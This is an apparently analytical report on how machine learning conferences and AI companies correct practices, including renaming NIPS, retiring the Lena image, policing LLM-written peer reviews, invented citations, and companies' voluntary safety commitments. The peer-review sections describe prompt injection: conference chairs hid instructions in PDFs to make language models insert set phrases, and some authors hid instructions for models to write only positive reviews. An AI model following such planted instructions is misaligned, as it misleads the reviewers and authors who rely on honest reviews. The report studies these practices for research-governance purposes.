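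In March 2018, professors and students at Johns Hopkins University asked the conference's board for a new name, to avoid a "hostile environment", according to Synced's *Poll Results Released* (2018). The board polled past attendees that summer, so anyone the atmosphere had kept away from the conference had no vote. About 30% of respondents supported a change (28% of men and 44% of women), while 31% were strongly against it, Packt Hub reported. These percentages imply that only about one respondent in eight was a woman, so the poll mainly recorded men's views on jokes at women's expense. Some researchers told The Register (2018) that the poll was unfair.

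In October the board kept the name, saying it saw no clear consensus and no much better alternative. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at NVIDIA, then started the petition, which eventually had 2,052 supporters. They included Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, according to Synced (2018). Some researchers threatened a boycott, and one sponsor, Recursion Pharma, said it was withdrawing its support. Gizmodo reported that on 16 November the board switched to NeurIPS, an abbreviation that a Stanford doctoral student had suggested.

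Some opponents thought puns were a poor reason to drop a famous name. The psychologist Steven Pinker was still objecting a year later in *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Aaronson remarked in an introduction that the new name emphasized the brain more just as the conference was moving away from it.

The board changed the name eight months after the Johns Hopkins letter, but less than four weeks after refusing to. It could do this alone because it controlled the website and the logo, though it had to pay a branding company and sponsors had to update their documents. Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers still use the old name, but NeurIPS is now the usual one. The conference still serves its 2026 handbook from a web address that contains the old acronym.

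It is harder to say whether the new name made the conference more welcoming to women, because there doesn't seem to be a study of that either. *NIPS Name Debate* called the change only a first step.

### The retirement of Lena

In 1973, engineers at the University of Southern California needed a test picture and scanned the head and shoulders of the model Lena Forsén from a *Playboy* centrefold. Other laboratories copied the file, and "Lena" became a standard test for methods of compressing or sharpening images. Researchers could compare a new method's results on the picture with those in earlier papers.

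By the mid-1990s some researchers wanted journals to ban the picture. David Munson, editor of an image processing journal for the engineering society IEEE, discussed their complaints in January 1996. He defended the picture for its mix of fine detail and smooth areas, but admitted it was no surprise that a mostly male field had picked a picture of an attractive woman. He encouraged authors to try other pictures but did not ban this one.

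Critics argued that a field with few women should not introduce students to its work with a picture from a men's magazine. Defenders replied that the cropped version shows only a face and a bare shoulder, and that dropping it would make new results harder to compare with old ones. In 2018 *Nature Nanotechnology* stopped considering papers that used the picture, and *Optical Engineering* began asking for a convincing scientific reason to use it. Forsén, the woman in the picture, said in a 2019 documentary that it was time she retired from tech.

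The IEEE Computer Society has refused new papers containing the Lena image since 1 April 2024. IEEE sent its editors *New Guidelines for Using the “Lena Image”* (2024) that February. In March, Terry Benzel of the Computer Society emailed members about the end of the picture's use, according to 404 Media.

IEEE's rule against using the Lena image came 28 years after Munson's note. By then, most machine learning researchers had long since moved from single photographs to collections such as ImageNet, so the rule was easy to obey and probably confirmed a decline that was already under way. Editors can also enforce it easily, because they only have to look at the figures. The rule covers only IEEE's own publications, and there doesn't seem to be a count of papers that have used Lena elsewhere since 2024.

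### New names on old papers

Publishers traditionally treated a published paper as a fixed record. A transgender researcher who wanted credit for early work had to list papers under a former name, revealing the transition to every employer. A public correction notice would have drawn more attention to it. Publishers worried that changing papers without a notice would confuse readers following a citation.

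Theresa Tanenbaum, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* in July 2020 for letting researchers change their names on published papers. By the end of that year, the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest computing society, had a policy allowing this. In July 2021, all 17 US national laboratories announced an agreement with major publishers to support name-change requests. NeurIPS changes names in its online proceedings with no questions asked, though it warns authors that this can make their papers harder to track and suggests talking to co-authors first.

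Researchers had mostly made these requests in private, so nobody can date the first complaint. Once the campaign was public, the main publishers agreed to them within a year or two. The publisher edits its own files, and the main drawbacks are the staff time required and some mismatched citations.

The weakness of name corrections, like that of dataset withdrawals, is that they don't reach existing copies. A publisher can correct its own page but not the reference lists of papers that cite the work. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, distributes a program that warns authors about incorrect names in their references. There seem to be no public figures on how many name-change requests publishers have granted or how often the old names still appear.

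### Reviews written by language models

A board can change its logo by itself, but a rule against using language models in reviewing depends on what thousands of unpaid reviewers do in private. Those reviewers also have more and more to read. ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and submit its answer, so the person judging a paper may never have read it. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned about 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026 and judged 21% of them entirely AI-generated, daily.dev reported.

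ICLR had allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. In November 2025, it threatened to reject the papers of reviewers whose reviews contained false claims or invented references. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged, but left the chairs to judge their quality. Afterwards, ICLR said it would drop reviewers who had repeatedly written bad reviews, but did not say how many there were.

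In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. One banned them completely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Nobody who preferred the looser policy had to work under the ban. To catch violations, the chairs added text to each PDF, invisible to human readers, instructing any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both by chance.

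Agarwal and colleagues reported that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. The chairs deleted these reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers for breaking the rule in more than half of their reviews. The 497 rejected papers belonged to 398 of the people caught, who had to review in order to submit their own work.

This trap works only on reviewers who upload the PDF and paste in the answer. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers in July, after the review process had ended. They left out those the chairs had caught, and 22.5% of the respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. If the respondents were typical, the trap caught roughly one rule-breaker in six. The share caught may be even lower, because people who broke the rule had less reason to answer a survey about it.

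The ban did change behaviour. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to either the ban or the looser policy, and ran a sample of their reviews through Pangram's detector. It classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the looser policy. Of the reviewers who explained why they had not used a language model, 61.7% mentioned the rules.

The ban had almost no effect on papers' chances of acceptance. The organisers took 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly assigned a tenth of them to the ban. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher, perhaps only because of their length.

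The trial compared two policies that many people broke, and it did not measure whether the reviews were accurate, so it does not show that a chatbot judges papers as well as a person does. Under the looser policy, 36.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted using the model in a forbidden way, such as asking it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who admitted doing something questionable often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed, and harsher penalties would not fix either problem.

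NeurIPS copied the trap in 2026, which caused some confusion. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, saw the hidden text after converting a PDF to a Word file and at first rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had planted the instruction. He told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that other papers might be rejected for the same reason. His assumption was reasonable, because authors had used the trick first. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found hidden instructions in 17 preprints, some of them for language models to write only positive reviews, and ICML called the practice misconduct.

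Auer also complained that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, said researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of getting pasted reviews. NeurIPS has not published a count of the reviewers it caught. In a survey by Kim and colleagues, several respondents called the method "already obsolete", since reviewers and newer models can get around it.

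Conferences are therefore trying other approaches. NeurIPS is experimenting with letting some reviewers consult a language model built into the reviewing site, while its track for evaluations and datasets bans such help entirely. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use a model must also submit their own original assessment, which senior chairs can compare with the final review. This requirement at least provides some evidence of the reviewer's own judgement, which is what conferences want, though a reviewer determined to cheat could still have a model write the original assessment.

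### Invented citations

Language models also make up references to papers that don't exist. These are easier to prove than AI-written prose because anyone can look for the paper. Goldman (January 2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had found more than 100 invented citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025. At least 53 accepted papers, about 1% of the total, contained one or more.

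NeurIPS considers such citations grounds for rejection or retraction, according to The Decoder, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of the papers it has retracted. Researchers disagreed about what to do. In a sarcastically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asked whether conferences should retract papers with such citations or let their authors correct them.

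Other conferences acted before publication. ICLR used a program to look up the references in every submission. Because the program made many mistakes, at least three people checked each paper it flagged. ACL rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference after finding that they cited non-existent work.

| Conference in 2026 | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | Invented references and other violations | 779 papers rejected, with no separate count for references |
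| ICML | Reviewing with a language model despite a ban | 497 papers rejected and 51 reviewers removed |
| ACL | Invented references in accepted papers | Over 100 papers rejected |
| NeurIPS, position papers | Text written largely by AI | 178 papers rejected, and authors of 123 more asked for proof of their own work |

The NeurIPS penalties are the most open to dispute, because they rest mainly on an AI-text detector, Pangram. The track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting new results, allowed authors to use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Pangram flagged every section of text in 28.2% of the submissions, up from 8.2% in 2025. NeurIPS (2026) then repeated the test on shorter passages, which is less likely to flag a whole page because of a few sentences, and set high thresholds for rejection. Pangram gave no false alarms on 159 conference papers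 from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It also gave none in the chairs' own test of permitted uses such as proofreading, but that test used only ten samples of text.

It is too early to know whether these penalties will deter anyone. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that the conference may give offenders' names to other conferences and journals that ask, so a penalty could affect someone beyond ICML. A researcher who has just lost a paper will probably be more careful next year, though that may only mean hiding the misconduct better.

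### A track for refutations

Overworked reviewers also accept papers that are wrong. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that challenge published work. Journals can correct or retract an article, but the big machine learning conferences mostly leave this to the authors. Critics often resort to blogs or social media, where no independent expert checks their criticism and later readers may never find it.

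A paper that won an award at ICML in 2022 claimed that condensing a dataset into a much smaller one could protect the privacy of the people in the original. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues replied that the method was no more private than a naive alternative, and that one of the assumptions in the paper's proof was stronger than the conclusion. ICML had no official way to attach their reply to the paper.

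Reviewers in the new track would consider whether a critique was rigorous, whether it concerned a central claim, and how influential the criticised paper was. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the two papers. Schaeffer and colleagues think critiques need their own track because ordinary reviewers often don't care about an old paper's mistakes, and a few have ties to its authors.

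One objection to the track is that conferences already publish important critiques. In 2021, for example, NeurIPS gave an award to one that questioned years of supposed progress in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that by then the field had wasted a lot of time. Some may also fear petty or hostile submissions, which the track's standards are meant to keep out.

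The most serious objection is that a refutation can be wrong. One team announced that a defence against manipulated images did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. An official track would have given the first version more authority. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion with the original authors, which should catch some mistakes but would take up more of the reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

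Their evidence is also partly anecdotal, as they admit, and they were involved in some of the disputes they describe. The evidence shows that serious errors get through, but not how often.

No conference seems to have adopted the proposal, although NeurIPS published it among its 2025 position papers. The closest thing is a trial, announced in NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, that makes an existing reproducibility challenge an official track of the 2026 conference in Sydney. Authors must first get their study accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and the study does not become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The track welcomes both failed and successful attempts to reproduce a result. A critique of a paper whose experiments work but don't support its conclusions would be harder to fit in.

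## What separates the corrections that lasted from those that did not?

The changes that people followed mostly required little sacrifice, and one body often controlled whatever had to change, such as a conference's name. But several changes that required little sacrifice failed, and one refusal has held despite requiring a very large one. Experience in the chemical industry, biology and fishing suggests that a rule also needs somebody who can notice violations and has a reason to punish them.

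The table's last column gives the results of the four tests in order: whether the rule still stands, whether people follow it, whether the harm fell, and whether people kept to the rule when that meant giving up something they wanted. A question mark means good evidence is missing or, for the last test, that people haven't clearly faced that choice. The entries for cost and legal risk are rough judgements.

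| Correction | Who complained | Time to response | Cost of complying | Gatekeeper | Substitute | Legal risk | Can outsiders check? | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's person labels removed | Its own team and outside critics | ? | Low | None | Cleaned version | None known | Partly | Yes, no, ?, ? |
| DukeMTMC withdrawn | Outside investigators | Months | Lost comparisons with earlier results | Conferences, from 2020 | Partial | Low for users | In papers only | Yes, no, ?, no |
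| LAION-5B withdrawn and replaced | Outside researchers | Two years after one warning, days after another | Low | None | Close | High | Rarely | Yes, ?, ?, ? |
| GPT-2 held back | OpenAI's staff | Months | Some lost attention | None | Smaller versions | None known | Yes | No, partly, ?, partly |
| Impact statements at NeurIPS | Researchers | Two years | An hour or two | NeurIPS | Not needed | None known | The text, not the research | Weakened, at first, ?, ? |
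| Code published with papers | Researchers | ? | Moderate | Conferences | Not needed | None known | Yes | Yes, mostly, ?, ? |
| Model cards | Researchers | ? | Low, except for admitting faults | None | Not needed | Some for companies that list risks | Yes | Yes, partly, ?, no |
| Errors in face analysis reduced | Outside researchers | Seven months | ? | None | Improved versions | ? | Yes | No rule, yes, yes, ? |
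| Face recognition sales to US police stopped | Researchers, campaigners, protesters | Two years | Low | None | Police had other suppliers | ? | Partly | Yes, mostly, ?, ? |
| Google's weapons pledge | Employees | Months | Low at first | None | Pentagon had other suppliers | None known | Rarely | No, ?, ?, no |
| Anthropic's two military limits | The company itself | Not applicable | Very high | None | Pentagon had other suppliers | High for refusing | Rarely | Yes, ?, ?, yes |
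| NIPS renamed | Attendees | Eight months | Low | The board | New name | None known | Yes | Yes, mostly, ?, ? |
| Lena retired | Researchers | 28 years at IEEE | Low | Editors | Many other pictures | None known | Yes | Yes, ?, ?, ? |
| New names on old papers | Transgender researchers | A year or two | Low | Publishers | Not needed | ? | Partly | Yes, ?, ?, ? |
| ICML's ban on AI-written reviews | Authors and organisers | ? | Hours of extra work | ICML | None | None known | Rarely | Yes, partly, ?, partly |

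The rule still stands in 11 of the 15 cases, but only four have good evidence that most of the people concerned changed their behavior. A fall in harm has been measured only in face analysis, and only Anthropic clearly kept to its rule despite serious consequences. That case is unusual because Anthropic was refusing to give up limits it already had.

### Five explanations and their exceptions

Exposure by outsiders often gets the people in charge to act. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ improved their face analysis soon after the Gender Shades audit, though they presumably wanted a more accurate product anyway. Exposure does less to change the behaviour of people whom the critics haven't named. An outside investigation got DukeMTMC taken down, but other researchers went on using copies.

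The new conference name caught on partly because it was easy to adopt. Ease isn't enough to make a correction last, since switching to the cleaned ImageNet is also easy and few developers have done it. It isn't strictly necessary either, since Anthropic kept its two limits despite very serious consequences.

Authors respond when a conference can reject their papers. Far more NeurIPS papers discussed their effects on society in 2020, when the conference required it, than a year later. But many ICML reviewers broke a ban on using language models even though the conference could reject their own papers for it. A penalty is a weak deterrent if people are unlikely to get caught, and they learn little from it if it seems random. One researcher told Nishi and colleagues that peer review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research.

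The Lena image was easy to retire because any detailed photograph can replace it. The cleaned ImageNet is again the exception among corrections with a ready substitute. Substitutes can also weaken a correction when they are available to the people it is meant to restrict. Amazon's refusal to sell face recognition to the police mattered less because the police could buy it from other companies.

The threat of prosecution probably explains why LAION acted within days in 2023. Weaker legal limits have had little effect. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial use, yet Peng and colleagues found nine GitHub repositories that offered models trained on it under commercial licences. Keras and PyTorch, two popular programming toolkits, also supply such models. When users asked whether companies could use them, a PyTorch representative passed on legal guidance that the models "may be considered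 derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but said there was no official answer. The new conference name, however, has lasted without any legal threat.

### What fifteen cases cannot settle

The renaming of NIPS worked and the withdrawal of DukeMTMC did not, and at least four differences between the cases could each explain why. The conference's board controlled its name, but nobody controlled the copies of the DukeMTMC videos. Using the new name took researchers almost no effort, while leaving out DukeMTMC could make a paper look weak. No other dataset allowed the same comparisons as DukeMTMC, whereas the new name completely replaced the old one. Anyone can see which name a conference uses, but not which data a company has trained on.

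Adding more cases of this kind would not help much. Five factors that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so 15 cases leave most combinations without an example. Some factors also tend to occur together. For example, a publisher that controls its own files can change an author's name itself, so the correction takes little effort from everyone else.

Comparisons between similar cases are more useful. In 2020, CVPR published papers that used DukeMTMC, while NeurIPS required its removal from two papers. The year, dataset and available substitutes were the same, so the most likely reason for the difference is that NeurIPS checked and insisted. The fall in impact statements after NeurIPS relaxed its rule also supports this explanation, although the conference changed its page limits at the same time. Of the five explanations, the gatekeeper explanation has the best support, but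 that support comes from two papers and one rule change.

### Responsible Care, a promise without penalties

Much better data exists for other industries. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to adopt. Its six codes, which contained more than 100 practices, required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Companies graded their own progress. The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

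In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used emissions reports that US law required from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous a spill would be, so a pound of the worst counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

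Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved no faster. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. This stricter model, however, relied only on firms that joined or left during the period. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. A member could therefore have truthfully reported great progress, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had probably contributed little to it.

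The programme seems to have done better on safety, possibly because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, or 0.66 by another method. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

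Responsible Care may also have protected its members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to other companies after the industry set up the programme. If so, companies had a good reason to keep it whether or not it reduced pollution.

King and Lenox thought that such programmes might need informed outsiders who could inspect companies and penalise them. Responsible Care adopted part of this remedy in 2005, when it made third-party certification compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant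 effect on accidents. Certifiers may have had little to enforce if the codes still required procedures instead of results. An auditor of NeurIPS checklists would also have little to enforce, since "no" is an acceptable answer.

The US nuclear industry had both inspection and penalties. King and Lenox describe how its self-regulatory body twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They attribute the programme's apparent success partly to this threat. The industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* likewise concludes from King's research that programmes work better when campaigners or governments can put pressure on members and someone impartial checks compliance.

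### Asilomar, where a pause became a condition of funding

Biologists provide the best-known example of researchers restraining themselves. By the early 1970s they could join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that genes from a tumour virus might end up in bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

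About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a quarrelsome meeting. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could face lawsuits and that labour officials might end up writing their rules. The warning strengthened their resolve to reach an agreement themselves. The next day, only four or five people voted against the proposed statement, which allowed most work to continue with safeguards. A day later, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed in July 1976.

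NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of this research. In December 1977 it barred Charles Thomas, a Harvard professor, from spending grant money on recombinant DNA because a safety form had missed the deadline. *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form* (Dahl, 1977) reported that Thomas had given the form to Harvard on time, but that it reached NIH more than three weeks late. NIH noticed the form was missing only after an environmental group asked for an investigation.

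A more serious case came in 1980, when a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), used recombinant genes in patients in Israel and Italy without permission from UCLA or NIH. NIH withheld $162,283 and put conditions on the professor's other grants. The government's Departmental Appeals Board upheld the penalties in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). NIH's current policy, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, still allows such penalties. It also covers privately funded projects at any organisation that receives NIH money for such research.

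People disagree about whether Asilomar succeeded. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) credits it with four decades of successful self-regulation. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genomics, objects that molecular biologists dominated the meeting and that competition led them to abandon most restrictions within a decade. At the time, the group Science for the People sent the conference an open letter asking it to continue the pause until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

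Fredrickson, who ran NIH when it wrote the guidelines and so was not a neutral historian, reports that the Asilomar agreements stayed largely intact until the end of 1978. According to the National Library of Medicine, NIH could relax the rules because experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. Loosening a rule for that reason is not a failure, but it means the guidelines were never tested on the hardest case, an experiment that is both very dangerous and very valuable to the people who want to do it.

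Asilomar doesn't separate the five explanations either, because several apply to it at once. The pause was short, a funder soon took over enforcement, and the scientists feared legislation. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Enforcement by a funder is the hardest part for machine learning to copy. Public agencies don't pay for most of the field's largest models, so they couldn't stop them by withholding grants.

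### Ostrom's conditions for self-government

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she reports that users often manage such resources well, sometimes better than governments do, although many economists expected each user to take too much until the resource ran out. She identified eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) analysed 91 studies and found these conditions well supported.

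Clear membership means that everybody knows who may use a shared resource and who must obey its rules. Conference organizers know who their authors and reviewers are, but anyone can copy a dataset or publish a model without joining anything. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, then released it soon after two graduate students, who had not agreed to any delay, released a model of the same size.

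Communities also need to monitor what their members do, which research papers make possible but not easy. Peng and colleagues could not identify the dataset a citation referred to in 42 of 446 cases, and only six of 60 papers they sampled gave a web address or other means of finding the data. A conference that wants to enforce its rule on withdrawn datasets could start by requiring authors to give the permanent dataset identifiers that Luccioni and colleagues proposed.

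The third condition is graduated sanctions, which are mild for a first offence and grow with repetition, according to the summary of Ostrom's findings in Psych Safety's *Beyond Markets and States*. ICML's penalties for AI-written reviews came close to this, since only the worst offenders were removed as reviewers. NeurIPS's conditional acceptances are a useful middle step between ignoring a problem and rejecting the paper.

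Ostrom seems to disagree with King and Lenox about who should monitor compliance. According to *Popular information*, the Nobel Prize's summary of Ostrom's work, insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders do, whereas King and Lenox wanted outsiders. The difference probably lies in who suffers from a violation. Fishermen who catch too much leave fewer fish for their neighbours, so the neighbours have a strong reason to watch them. A chemical company that pollutes hurts other chemical companies mainly through the industry's reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect that reputation by changing what the public thinks.

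This also fits the record of conferences, which have rejected far more papers over careless reviewing, which hurts other researchers, than over harm to people outside the field. Ostrom's evidence therefore gives good reason to trust researchers with rules that protect one another, but much less reason to trust them alone with those that protect everyone else.

### Could attitudes be changing more slowly?

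Counting violations soon after a rule appears may miss a slower change in what researchers consider acceptable. The campaign against the Lena picture, for example, would have looked like a failure in 2006, ten years after an IEEE editor declined to ban the image.

Peng and colleagues describe a similar delay with Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face recognition test published in 2007. Its creators first promoted its variety of pictures. In 2019 they added a warning that it lacked diversity and that nobody should use it to show that a commercial product works. By then companies were using it heavily, accounting for 41 of the 49 results added to its website after 2016, compared with 3 of the 38 added before 2014. Peng and colleagues suggest that critics of datasets also had more public attention by the late 2010s and found it easier to publish, for instance at FAccT, a conference on fairness and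 accountability founded in 2018.

Surveys show that many researchers support stronger rules in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, found that a strong majority thought the field's institutions should review work for possible harms before publication. The interviews in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* are less encouraging. One interviewee said of AI that "self-governance is the only thing that seems to be happening". An AI expert weighed the danger of putting "the foxes in charge of the chicken coop" against the value of expertise.

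A single survey can't show that attitudes are changing, and people who approve of a rule may still break it. Stronger evidence would come from asking the same questions every few years and checking what researchers do when a requirement lapses. The closest thing to such a check is the drop in impact statements in 2021, but authors had been writing them for only a year, a short time to form a habit.

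## How well have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

Since 2023 the largest AI companies have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and hold back any that they can't make safe. By the end of 2024 they had, on average, published evidence of doing about half of what they had promised the White House. There is less evidence about the promises that are expensive to keep, and it is mixed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause without having had to keep it, whereas OpenAI slowed work on an unreleased model in August 2026, as its own rules required.

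### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more signed that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies meant to keep the commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments.

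| Commitment | What the companies promised | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outsiders try to make models do dangerous things | 3 |
| Sharing information | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 4 |
| Model security | Protect the weights of unreleased models from theft | 3 |
| Reports from outsiders | Reward people who find flaws | 2 |
| Marking AI content | Help people recognise pictures and sound made by AI | 4 |
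| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 7 |
| Research on risks | Study bias, threats to privacy and other harms | 4 |
| Public benefit | Work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about AI | 3 |

The wording left some large gaps. In July 2023 the commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could have launched a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the strongest at the time, without testing it or violating the commitments. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. The White House never set up a way to monitor what the companies did.

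In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made more specific promises to a group of governments. About half had also signed the White House commitments, and the others included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a frontier safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company also promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. The British lawmakers who complained about Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro accused the company of breaking these commitments.

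In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with a safety framework by early 2026. At least four of the 16 original Seoul signatories therefore still had no framework that the two researchers considered similar to the others, a year after the deadline.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues gave a company a point for each question where the company's own published documents showed that it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The average was 53%. The six highest-scoring companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had all signed the commitments in the first round and belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety.

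The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned eight of a possible 15 points.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might have an excellent programme for catching employees who steal models and a good reason not to describe it. Some companies had also signed commitments that hardly applied to them, since a business that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights to protect. The researchers read hundreds of documents and used an AI search engine to find more, but they could have missed evidence that was hard to find on a company's website.

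A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, because large companies with established safety teams could earn many points by describing what they already did. OpenAI, for example, had hired outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and promised the White House it would do this sort of testing four months later.

Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and a comparison with companies that never signed would help to show whether signing changed companies' behaviour. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme looked successful until King and Lenox compared its members with other companies. For future commitments, Wang and colleagues suggest the simpler remedy of having each company publish, six months after signing, what it has done about each commitment. This would also help to show whether the company had changed its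 behaviour.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can do nearly everything on the White House list while it continues to release models. Keeping a promise to stop requires a much larger sacrifice. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework.

The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. Anthropic would test its models for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model had one, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 was for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what such models would require. If a model was about to reach a new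 level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic later described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe, unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. But Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception in a footnote, which could have applied to an ordinary competitor. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also have to press the US government to act.

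Anthropic carried out the first demanding part of the policy. In May 2025 it introduced ASL-3 safeguards, including programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. In a post explaining its later changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these programs and says that it could afford them.

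In the same month, May 2025, Anthropic also shortened the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It had previously made an exception for highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a foreign state, but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-controlled insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

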